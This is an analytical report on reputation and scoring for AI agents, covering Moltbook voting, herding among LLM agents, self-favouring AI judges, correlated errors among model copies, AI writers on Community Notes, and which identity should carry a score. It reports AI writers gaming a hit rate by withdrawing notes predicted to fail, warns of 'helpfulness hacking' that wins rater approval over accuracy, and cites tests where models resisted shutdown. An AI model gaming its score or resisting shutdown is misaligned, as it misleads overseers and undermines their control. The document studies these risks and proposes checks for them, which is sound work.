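Moltbook's agents run on software called OpenClaw. Every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. A separate reference file included advice to upvote good posts, but for the first month the checklist had no step for voting. Zerhoudi and colleagues think this explains the lack of votes, because agents follow the checklist and ignore suggestions made elsewhere.

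A test of this idea used archived copies of the files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. A limit on new agents' activity cut first-day actions by 88%. Around the start of March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

The evidence about voting is much weaker. The new checklist also included an instruction to upvote whatever agents "genuinely enjoy". Afterwards, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The data cover only four days after the change, so a larger effect may have come later. But the experiment doesn't show that agents vote when instructed to, or that they vote well. The limit on new agents is also poor evidence for the theory, because the server enforces it whether or not an agent reads about it.

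Some agents may express disapproval in words instead of votes. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents over one month, found that they enforced community norms by objecting in comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no such enforcement, and their classifier labelled only 0.01% of replies as conflicts. De Marzo and colleagues' results are closer to those of *MoltNet*. About 36% of the posts they analysed had at least one comment containing a word from a list of disagreement terms. If agents object in writing, a score built from votes misses most of their criticism.

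### Karma as a sign of trust

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) view karma much more favourably in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. They found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its follower count, and call karma a "robust indicator of agent-native trust". They think agents prefer to follow others with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, report a correlation of 0.001 between karma and follower count.

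The samples were very different. Zerhoudi and colleagues had 108,490 agent profiles, including the accounts with enormous karma and hardly any posts. Ting and colleagues sought 10,000 posts, but limits on Moltbook's data service left them with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Dividing the average number of connections in their network (4.164) by its density (0.011) gives an estimate of only about 380 agents. A sample drawn from posts and comments also leaves out agents that registered but never posted or commented.

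A few extreme accounts can nearly eliminate an ordinary correlation. If ten agents have karma scores of 1 to 10, and each has as many followers as karma, the correlation is 1. Adding one agent with a karma of 1,000 and five followers lowers it to −0.04. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, would still be 0.84. Extreme accounts probably explain much of the gap, though neither study published the check that would confirm this.

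Even a reliable correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers wouldn't show trust, because accounts that arrived early or that the site displays prominently would gain both, whatever the quality of their posts. None of these studies tested whether karma predicts the quality of an agent's next post, a test needed to show that karma works as a reputation. Adler and de Alfaro ran this kind of test for Wikipedia authors.

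Moltbook's agents also have unusually little reason to judge carefully, because they share no product and lose nothing when a bad post does well. In the company's code base, by contrast, an agent that approves a broken function may have to work with it the next day.

### Agents that follow one another

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how agents judge when judging is their task. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unknown songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Some agents could not see the others' choices. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds", where every song started with no recommendations, and saw how many each song had received so far.

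The experiment tested 13 models and measured how far their recommendations moved from those of agents who chose alone. The shift was about nine times as large as among people when agents saw the counts, and about four times as large when the list also put the most popular songs first. People tended to correct early mistakes. In 15 of 16 worlds, their later choices were closer to what people chose alone. The AI populations showed no such tendency on average when the list was in order of popularity.

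More capable models followed the crowd less. With the ordered list, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and the size of the shift was −0.85, and GPT-5 was close to the human level. Models from late 2026 might follow the crowd even less. The comparison with people is rough, because the people heard the songs and the agents only read the lyrics. But each AI population consisted of copies of one model, and the company's team might too.

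Copying others is reasonable if they know more. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched for a high-reward location and could see one another's guesses. The language-model agents copied more than people did, but how much an agent copied correlated only weakly with its reward (0.25). For two standard search algorithms, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.90. The language models apparently copied guesses with little regard for the reward each guess had earned.

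Copying also affects scores that rely on edits. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside a timed test, and used it to help one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduces most of the patterns on the wiki with simple models in which agents copy whatever the page shows them. An agent that repeats text because it is there hasn't approved it in any useful sense, but a survival score would count the repetition as approval.

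### Judges that prefer their own work

AI judges' bias towards their own model family also matters when they compare AI work with human work. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reported that models of the GPT-4 generation favoured their own text. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products and between academic papers, and found that they preferred those described by a language model. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises a later experiment with job applications, which measured the models' bias towards résumés they had written at 67% to 82%.

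Better résumés might explain that preference, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models also preferred their own output to better human work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees, which no model met. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, which have no simple test of success.

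Agreement between AI and human raters may not hold when an AI has to compare its own work with a person's. In EigenBench, models and people disagreed about kindness no more than people disagreed among themselves, but no judge had to make that comparison.

Agents seem to favour their own style more than their own name. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which coding agents graded code labelled with different authors. Claude graded code labelled as its own and code labelled as the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about equally, while Codex slightly preferred code with its own label to code with Claude's. Both gave slightly higher grades to code labelled as human. These results suggest little brand loyalty, but the test didn't measure whether an agent prefers code that looks like its own, and hiding the author's name wouldn't remove that preference.

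Ratings can get worse when agents see which model wrote each answer. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four models from different developers answered difficult science questions and voted on the best answer. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81% of the time without names and 88% with them, although two of the other models were slightly more accurate when working alone. GPT-5's answer won 30% of the questions without names and 41% with them.

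The company can ignore an agent's votes for itself, as WikiTrust did. Copies of an agent that share its blind spots are a harder problem.

### How many judges the copies amount to

When agent A commits a change, the other five agents can judge it. Suppose each gives the right verdict 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

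Now suppose the five are copies of one model. The model always misjudges 10% of changes, so all five copies are wrong together on those. On the rest, each copy is wrong one time in nine, independently of the others. Each copy is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 89% of the time, and adding copies cannot raise this above 90%.

We can express the loss as an effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much:

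effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0.44 in this example.

| Judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, copies | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 1.8 |
| 25 | 99.96% | 90% | 2.1 |

Votes from copies of the same agent never count as more than 2.25 independent judges, however many copies vote. Their agreement is also misleading, because when none of five copies can detect a fault, all five will confidently approve the work.

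Models from different developers also share mistakes. Working alone, Tian and colleagues' four models answered 85.4%, 84.8%, 85.9% and 68.2% of the science questions correctly. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have failed on about 0.1% of the questions. In the group experiment, no agent found the right answer to 4.5% of them. Some of that gap may come from the agents reading one another's answers, and some questions are hard for every model. In one case, three models gave the same wrong count of the stars that a telescope instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the four overall, had the right answer but was outvoted.

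### Possible repairs

The easiest change is to make reviewing an explicit task. Moltbook's later history suggests that more votes alone won't help much, since upvotes became common but downvotes stayed rare. Telling agents to upvote what they enjoy prompts only praise. The company could instead require each reviewer to run the code and name the worst fault it finds, or to choose the better of two versions.

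Reviewers should also give their verdicts before they see one another's. When Tian and colleagues showed agents the votes so far, the answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time, up from 54%. *POIROT* (2026) had teams of agents vote on which of them had caused a failure. When the agents first read one another's accounts of their own work, the share of votes that were unanimous rose from 0–39% to 30–79%, depending on the model and the benchmark. In one set of cases, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's decision didn't improve because the agents now made their mistakes together.

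Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the correlation between judges' mistakes fell from 0.44 to 0.1, five judges would count as 3.6 independent judges instead of 1.8. To measure that correlation, the company has to know which verdicts were wrong. How often the agents agree isn't enough, because good judges also agree when they are right.

A company that has copies of the same AI agent review its code changes needs people to check some of those reviews, because every copy may miss the same fault. Suppose the company's engineers check 50 changes that an agent has reviewed and agree with 40 of its verdicts. The agent's accuracy is then about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. This is too rough to rank two good reviewers, but if half the changes were faulty, it would easily identify an agent that approves everything, since that agent would be right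 only about half the time. The engineers should pick the changes at random and include unanimous approvals, because those are where a fault that every copy misses would be. The company could also leave all the rating to people, as Community Notes does for fact-checking notes written by AI, if it had enough people willing to do it.

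## Human raters scoring AI contributors on Community Notes

People already rate the work of AI agents on a large scale in Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes to correct posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to all its users only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, a requirement known as bridging. The program began in 2021 with only human writers, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. X scores AI and human notes the same way, and only people rate them.

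### How raters approve a note

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the program records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The scoring method comes from *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter staff that uses the program's original name. It predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

predicted rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is the overall mean, h is the rater's leniency, i is the note's helpfulness, f is the rater's viewpoint and g is the note's viewpoint. The program looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far. It infers f from the notes the rater liked before, not from stated politics, and on X, f closely follows the political left and right.

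A note's status depends only on i. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a note with an i of at least 0.40 counts as helpful and appears under the post, a note with an i below −0.05 counts as unhelpful, and any note in between stays undecided.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (h = 0), and two notes each get eight helpful ratings out of ten:

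| | Left-leaning raters (f = −1) | Right-leaning raters (f = 1) | g | i | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Note 2 | 8 of 8 say helpful | 0 of 2 say helpful | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |

For note 2, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. The match between viewpoints explains most of the left's high ratings, so little of them counts towards i. A plain vote count would have given the two notes the same score.

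The real calculation also penalises large values. In the original version, the penalty was five times as heavy on μ, h and i as on the viewpoints, so the program attributed ratings to viewpoint wherever possible. The penalty also pulls i towards zero when a note has few ratings, which puts late notes at a disadvantage.

The program also scores its raters. The original version ignored raters whose early ratings matched notes' provisional results less than 66% of the time. Since September 2022, people have also needed a record of agreeing with the final results before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied 1,202 raters who were active before and after that change. The correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that raters in the minority began to rate as they expected the majority to.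 The correlation would also have fallen if raters had become fairer to the other side. If the researchers are right, the people who rate AI writers' notes are partly guessing how other raters will rate them.

### The rules for AI writers

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for AI writers. A new writer must pass an entry test, in which it submits notes that receive no ratings. A program checks the latest 50. At least 95% of them must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A model trained on past ratings then estimates how well people would receive each note. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that people rated helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

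After that, the writer's reputation score is its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

A writer with 15 helpful notes, five unhelpful ones and 80 undecided ones has a hit rate of 10%. The main calculation covers the last 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't lose standing for choosing posts that few people see. X compares this figure with the hit rate over the writer's last 100 notes and uses the higher one to set a daily quota:

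| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises much faster than the hit rate. At a 10% hit rate, a writer that uses its whole quota produces about five more helpful notes than unhelpful ones each day. At 20%, the difference is about 100. The quota also falls quickly after failures. A writer can submit only five notes a day if three of its last five decided notes were unhelpful, and only two if eight of its last ten were.

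Human notes, on average, fall short of these standards. Among those with a result or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would get the minimum quota of five notes a day.

The hit rate also affects which posts an AI writer can see. X sorts posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. The smallest has about 430 posts a day and is open to every AI writer. The largest has about 24,000 and is open only to writers with a hit rate of at least 5%, few unhelpful notes and a surplus of at least 100 helpful notes over the last 90 days. The score therefore determines how much an agent can do as well as how it ranks, so it is close to an explicit reward.

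### The largest writer

Of the 65 accounts that began the entry test, 32 went on to publish notes for people to rate, and 19 of those are still active. Of the other 33, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never published anything, and five failed on quality. Because the test rejected so few accounts for quality, most of the sorting happens afterwards, through the ratings.

One AI writer, the Community Writer, produces far more notes than any other. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all notes proposed on X, including those by people, and 52% of the notes that raters found helpful. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they run both the platform and this writer. They say the Community Writer uses only the public interface and follows the same quotas as other AI writers, and they have published its code.

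Outsiders took some time to learn who ran the most productive accounts. In May 2026, the news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes that month, and described the operators as hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six dominant accounts.

The Community Writer gets a small share of the ratings partly because it withdraws notes that start badly, and a withdrawn note stops collecting ratings. Its notes may also be easier to agree on, but the 22% figure alone doesn't establish that.

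The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside analysis of all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, also favoured them. It found that raters approved 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But people can write about any post, while AI writers see only posts that other users have already questioned, so the comparison partly reflects which posts each group wrote about.

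R Street also found that AI writers needed about 304 ratings for every helpful note, while human writers needed 908. At R Street's estimate of 1.5 minutes per rating, even the AI writers required 7.6 hours of volunteers' time for each displayed note. A company with a few engineers couldn't spend that long rating every change, although it also wouldn't need agreement across a political divide.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

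Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. 42,521 raters gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

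Li and Bakker ran the study independently of X, but both had worked with X staff on *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), the paper that proposed letting AI agents write notes while people kept control of the ratings.

Raters found 13.07% of the AI writer's notes helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The comparison is uneven because the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes had more time to collect ratings and a more prominent position, so the median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. The formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a good AI note could fail to be rated helpful because it arrived late.

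Li and Bakker adjusted for this in several ways:

| Notes compared | Helpful, AI | Helpful, human |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Scored only by people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The human advantage is statistically clear in the first two rows, but the other four show no clear difference. The percentages in the last row are low because few people had rated every note on a post. In that comparison, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), and the difference was statistically clear.

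Individual ratings also favoured the AI notes. Raters near the political centre scored them about 0.1 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger views, especially on the right. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the pairs were ties, the AI note scored higher in 15.8% and the human note scored higher in 13.2%.

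One check, however, slightly favored the human writers: when every post counted equally, the AI note had the higher platform score in 46.4% of pairs. Overall, the AI writer did about as well as people on the same posts, and possibly a little better. X labels AI notes, so raters' feelings about AI may have affected all these results.

The official hit rate would have removed much of the distortion, because it leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings and subtracts unhelpful ones. Raters found 1.12% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of the human notes. The official hit rate over the three months would be about 17% for the AI writer and about 16% for the human writers combined.

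### What raters like and dislike

Raters can give reasons for their ratings. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%). Raters who were critical of a note called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%). There was no clear difference in how often critics called AI and human notes incorrect (24.0% and 22.6%).

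The most obvious weakness of AI notes was that many weren't needed. Critics gave this reason for 36.6% of AI notes, compared with 25.7% of human notes. Often the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street found the same pattern, citing an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke about pop culture.

Human raters are well placed to catch this fault. Checking the note's sources would not reveal it, because every statement in the note can be true.

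### What the largest writer does with its score

The Community Writer uses past ratings at nearly every stage of its work. It first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and on the largest feed it drops 83% of posts at this stage. This saves effort but also removes some posts on which people have written a helpful note. The feed contains 73.4% of such posts before the filter and 55.8% after it.

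Two versions of the language model Grok then research each remaining post and draft notes. One has had extra training on Community Notes data, including what people found helpful. Each can produce up to three drafts, and the model from the entry test picks the best.

The drafts then pass through several filters. Two of them mainly predict whether raters will find a note helpful. One is a version of Grok trained to make that prediction, and the other compares the draft with the writer's 100 most recent helpful notes and 100 recent failures. A third filter takes screenshots of the post and the cited sources and checks whether they support the note. For example, if a note says that a photograph is old, the source has to contain the same photograph.

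After publication, the Community Writer checks the ratings every minute. X tells it how many raters on the left, in the centre and on the right have responded, and what they objected to. Once a note has three ratings, the Community Writer can withdraw it if it predicts the note will fail, although the required confidence is higher with three or four ratings than with five.

An AI writer can avoid having a bad note subtracted from its score by withdrawing it before it is marked unhelpful, though the note still counts in the total. The writer with 15 helpful notes, five unhelpful ones and 80 undecided ones scores 10%. If it had withdrawn the five bad notes in time, the published formula would give the same 100 notes a score of (15 − 0)/100, or 15%, and its quota would be 200 notes a day instead of 50.

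Withdrawing notes early saves volunteers' time, which is scarce. Fifty-four percent of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, too few for most notes to earn a helpful rating. But the difference between the two hit rates comes from predicting the verdict, not from better writing.

The hit rate also discourages writers from writing useful notes on divisive subjects. A correct note on such a subject may please only one side and stay undecided, which lowers the hit rate as much as an undecided note with nothing useful in it. A writer that wants a larger quota therefore does better to choose another post.

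The false posts that every writer skips don't affect anyone's hit rate. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in October 2026 that 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections had no note on display, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). This shows how much a hit rate can leave out, though it doesn't prove that AI writers avoided the subject, since notes may have existed and failed to win agreement.

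### Learning what helps or learning the raters

An AI writer trained on ratings could raise its hit rate in two ways. It could learn to write notes that are accurate, relevant and clear, or it could learn to use features that raters tend to approve of even when a note is wrong, such as a calm tone and a long list of links.

Li and colleagues warned in their 2025 plan of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI writers become good at producing persuasive but inaccurate notes. They expected the danger to grow as models got better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. Three of the X staff who worked on that plan later worked on the Community Writer.

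Miller and colleagues' evaluation is inconclusive because it measures approval, views, speed and the number of ratings used, but not whether the notes are true. Its raters also come from the same community that supplied the training data.

Some evidence suggests that raters respond to accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017, and another that implied Donald Trump was no longer president. Raters approved neither. The protest note still did harm, because screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim. An undecided note like this would count the same in the hit rate as a harmless one.

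*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Over a third of the notes on posts judged accurate dealt with context or details without disputing the main claim. But Grok's verdicts are a poor way to evaluate the Community Writer, which also runs on Grok and may make the same mistakes.

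In February 2026, X introduced notes that people and AI revise together. Grok writes a draft, volunteers suggest changes, and Grok decides which to adopt. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted suggestions based on subjective judgments about policy. The largest gains in the helpfulness score followed suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, which suggests that raters did not care only about tone. However, the analysis of gains covered only 285 revisions, and collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

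Other evidence suggests that people rate some inaccurate notes helpful, and a writer trained on those ratings could learn from such notes. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an automated checker disputed the correctness of 14.0% of health notes that people had rated helpful, and the relevance of 11.7%. These aren't exact error rates, because the checker also makes mistakes. However, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), medical professionals in an earlier study judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

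The most direct test would be to have experts check a random sample of approved notes without knowing who wrote them. The sample should include notes by the Community Writer, by people and by AI writers not trained on ratings, preferably on the same posts. If training raised the Community Writer's approval rate while the accuracy of its approved notes fell, it would be learning to win raters' approval rather than to be accurate. With 300 notes in each group, a difference between 95% and 88% accuracy would be clear. Li and Bakker's writer would make a useful comparison because they built it from general-purpose models, although raters still had some influence on it through the platform's approval model, which it used as a final check.

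Researchers could also test the filter that predicts approval. They could change one date or figure in each accurate note to make it false, then compare the filter's predictions for the two versions. The filter can search the web, so it has a fair chance of detecting the error. If its predictions barely changed, it would be responding mainly to style.

A third test would measure what readers learn. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tested human-written notes this way by randomly assigning Twitter users to see misleading posts with or without a note. Those who saw notes that the algorithm had selected were 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim. Repeating the experiment with AI notes would show whether they inform readers as well as pleasing raters. It would have to include some accurate posts, because a persuasive false note would also make people less likely to believe a post, and this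 would be recognizable as harm only if the post was accurate.

The company with six coding agents could run a similar check with less effort. If it trained an agent on its engineers' approvals, it could count how many approved changes later caused a fault. If the approval rate rose but faults did not fall, that would suggest the agent had mostly learned what the engineers like to see.

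## Which identity carries the score

If the company's engineers find that an agent's approved changes keep causing faults, they can lower its score. The lower score is useful only if the agent keeps the same name and whatever runs under that name next month still resembles what wrote the faulty code. People mostly meet both conditions, because they usually give something up by taking a new name and are still the same person if they do.

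### Why free names make newcomers suspect

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed what happens when anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation without penalty. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Players can see the full history of the name they face, but not who is using it. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers take their places.

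When names are permanent, everyone keeps cooperating if players follow one rule, which is to defect against anyone who broke the rule in the last round and cooperate with everyone else. A player who breaks it gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so breaking it is worthwhile only if the player is more likely than not to leave before then.

This rule fails when players can freely change names. A player can defect, take a new name, meet partners who cooperate with newcomers, and defect again. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single vandal or one accidental defection would end cooperation for everybody.

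What does work is to treat newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues": veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. If α is 0.1 and the population is large, veterans need to do this about 58% of the time. A veteran who cheats gains 1 point, then returns under a new name and expects to lose

0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1

The 0.9 at the front is the chance of still being in the game. The terms in brackets reflect the mix of opponents. Nine in ten are veterans, and the returning player loses 2 points when a veteran defects. The tenth is another newcomer, whom the player could have exploited for an extra point under the old name. The gain and the loss cancel, so the player gains nothing overall by cheating.

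The dues are wasteful because, with each defection, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains only 1. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff falls from 1 point per round to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is 0.95 when α is 0.1 and 0.89 when α is 0.2. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better.

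Adler and de Alfaro's low starting score for new Wikipedia authors is a form of dues, and the proof suggests that a better formula wouldn't spare honest beginners these dues as long as accounts are free. Friedman and Resnick cite an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After a stranger deceived them for months, members agreed to prove they were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

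### Fees and names that nobody can replace

An entry fee serves the same purpose openly, because anyone who drops a name has to pay again. But the same fee deters poor players more than rich ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. With α at 0.1, the fee has to be about 111 units to stop a rich player from cheating and returning (0.9 × 0.01 × 111 = 1). That fee is worth about 111 points to a poor player, who can earn only about 10 points in an average stay and so never joins.

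"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends names that their holders can't replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person one certificate per community. People can still join under an ordinary name, but members have good reason to distrust anyone who does. Newcomers with a certificate don't have to accept worse treatment while they build a reputation, because they can't get a second certificate and start over.

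An encryption method called a blind signature can keep the certificate private. Friedman and Resnick compare it to an envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto a letter inside, which bears a name the intermediary never sees.

This scheme relies on counting people. An intermediary can check whether Alice already has a certificate, but to issue one certificate per AI agent, it would have to decide what counts as one agent.

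### Five possible bearers

| Possible bearer of the score | What it is | How an operator could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The name attached to each change | Register another |
| Model weights | The trained numbers that make up the model, often shared by many customers | Switch to another model |
| Prompt and tools | The instructions and software around the model | Edit them |
| Running copy | One process, with its memory of the task | Stop it and start another |
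| Operator | The person or company that runs the agent | Form a new company or hide who is in charge |

Philosophers have asked a related question about what a chatbot user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the model or the hardware. As Congdon (2025) summarises the reasons in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the same chips handle many conversations, a conversation can move between chips, and a provider can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to destroy the conversation partner.

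After such a switch, a user may feel that the agent is the same even though its code has become much worse, so a reputation system needs more than that feeling. The company has to ask whether a candidate's past performance predicts its future performance, and whether a lower score harms someone who can change the agent's behaviour.

### When the model changes or multiplies

Suppose colleagues kept 90 of agent A's first 100 changes, and the supplier then installs a worse model, whose changes they keep only 60% of the time. After 20 more changes, 12 of which are kept, A's overall record is still 102 out of 120, or 85%. The supplier bears any loss of reputation, but this scoring method delays that loss.

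*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes that a system remains the same system only while its trustworthiness stays the same. By that standard, A's old record ended with the update. But the company can't apply the standard until it has measured the new model's trustworthiness, and it wanted the score to provide that measurement. And if every update erased the record, a supplier that improved its agent each month would face a newcomer's disadvantages each month.

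The company could compromise by keeping the old record but giving it less weight. If it counts A's first 100 changes as ten, with nine kept, the 20 new changes bring the estimate down to 21 out of 30, or 70%. To do this, the company would need to log which model wrote each change, as well as which account.

Running many copies of an agent can also produce misleading scores. Suppose a supplier runs 1,000 copies under separate names, and each change they submit has an 80% chance of being accepted. After ten changes each, about 107 copies will have perfect records by luck alone (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107). The supplier can offer those to customers and retire the rest. Their records would be genuine, but the next change from any of them would still have only an 80% chance of being accepted.

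A shared record prevents this. It also predicts well, as long as the copies use the same weights, prompt and tools on similar work. But it barely penalizes a single copy. If one copy takes a shortcut and its change fails, the success rate over a record of 10,000 changes falls by about 0.01 percentage points. The supplier bears that loss and would hardly notice it unless many copies failed.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that whether to treat copies as one agent may also depend on their goals. In their example, Anna is blamed for whatever she or her identical twin, Betty, does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame, and only punishing both will work.

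Copies of an AI agent could be like either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which told models that a computer held the only copy of them. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted it more. This is some evidence that those models treated the existence of other copies as a kind of survival, but it is too little to settle how to score a thousand copies.

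### When the prompt or the owner changes

If the company moved agent D's documentation prompt from one model to another, some of D's record could move with it. In EigenBench, instructions explained far more of the variation in kindness scores than the choice of model did. Keeling and Street (2026) use "characters" for the person-like things with apparently stable dispositions that language models can simulate. A prompt is one way to specify a character.

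Skill is less likely to move with the prompt. An instruction to check every date won't help a model that can't follow the code. The company could therefore keep D's record for tone but start a new one for accuracy. The prompt is only text, so a low score matters only to whoever wrote it or uses it, and that person can change a few lines and rename it.

An agent can keep the same model, prompt and tools when it is sold. Its past work then remains a good guide to its skill, at least for a while, but a poor guide to its conduct, because the new operator can give it different instructions. The seller has already been paid for the agent's reputation, so the buyer bears any later loss.

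ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on Ethereum and other blockchains, makes such transfers easy. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain that each identity is a token that can change hands, and that customers' feedback is tied to the agent's number. A transfer clears the payment address but not the feedback. The owner can also replace the file that describes the agent without getting a new number.

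A buyer might want a good name in order to misuse it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that customers trust with more money as its reputation grows. Leaving aside the costs of good service and of tying up a deposit, the immediate advantage of cheating is

(θ − f − κₛ)v − κᵣ

Here v is the money that customers entrust to the agent, θ is the share it can steal, f is its honest fee, κₛ is the share it must deposit and would forfeit by cheating, and κᵣ is the cost of starting again. Suppose an agent handles $10,000, could steal 60% of it, charges 5% and can start again for $100. Without a deposit, cheating earns it $5,400 more than honest work in that period. If it handles $1,000, the difference is $450. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting by bringing the agent more money to handle, although it also gives the agent more future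 business to lose.

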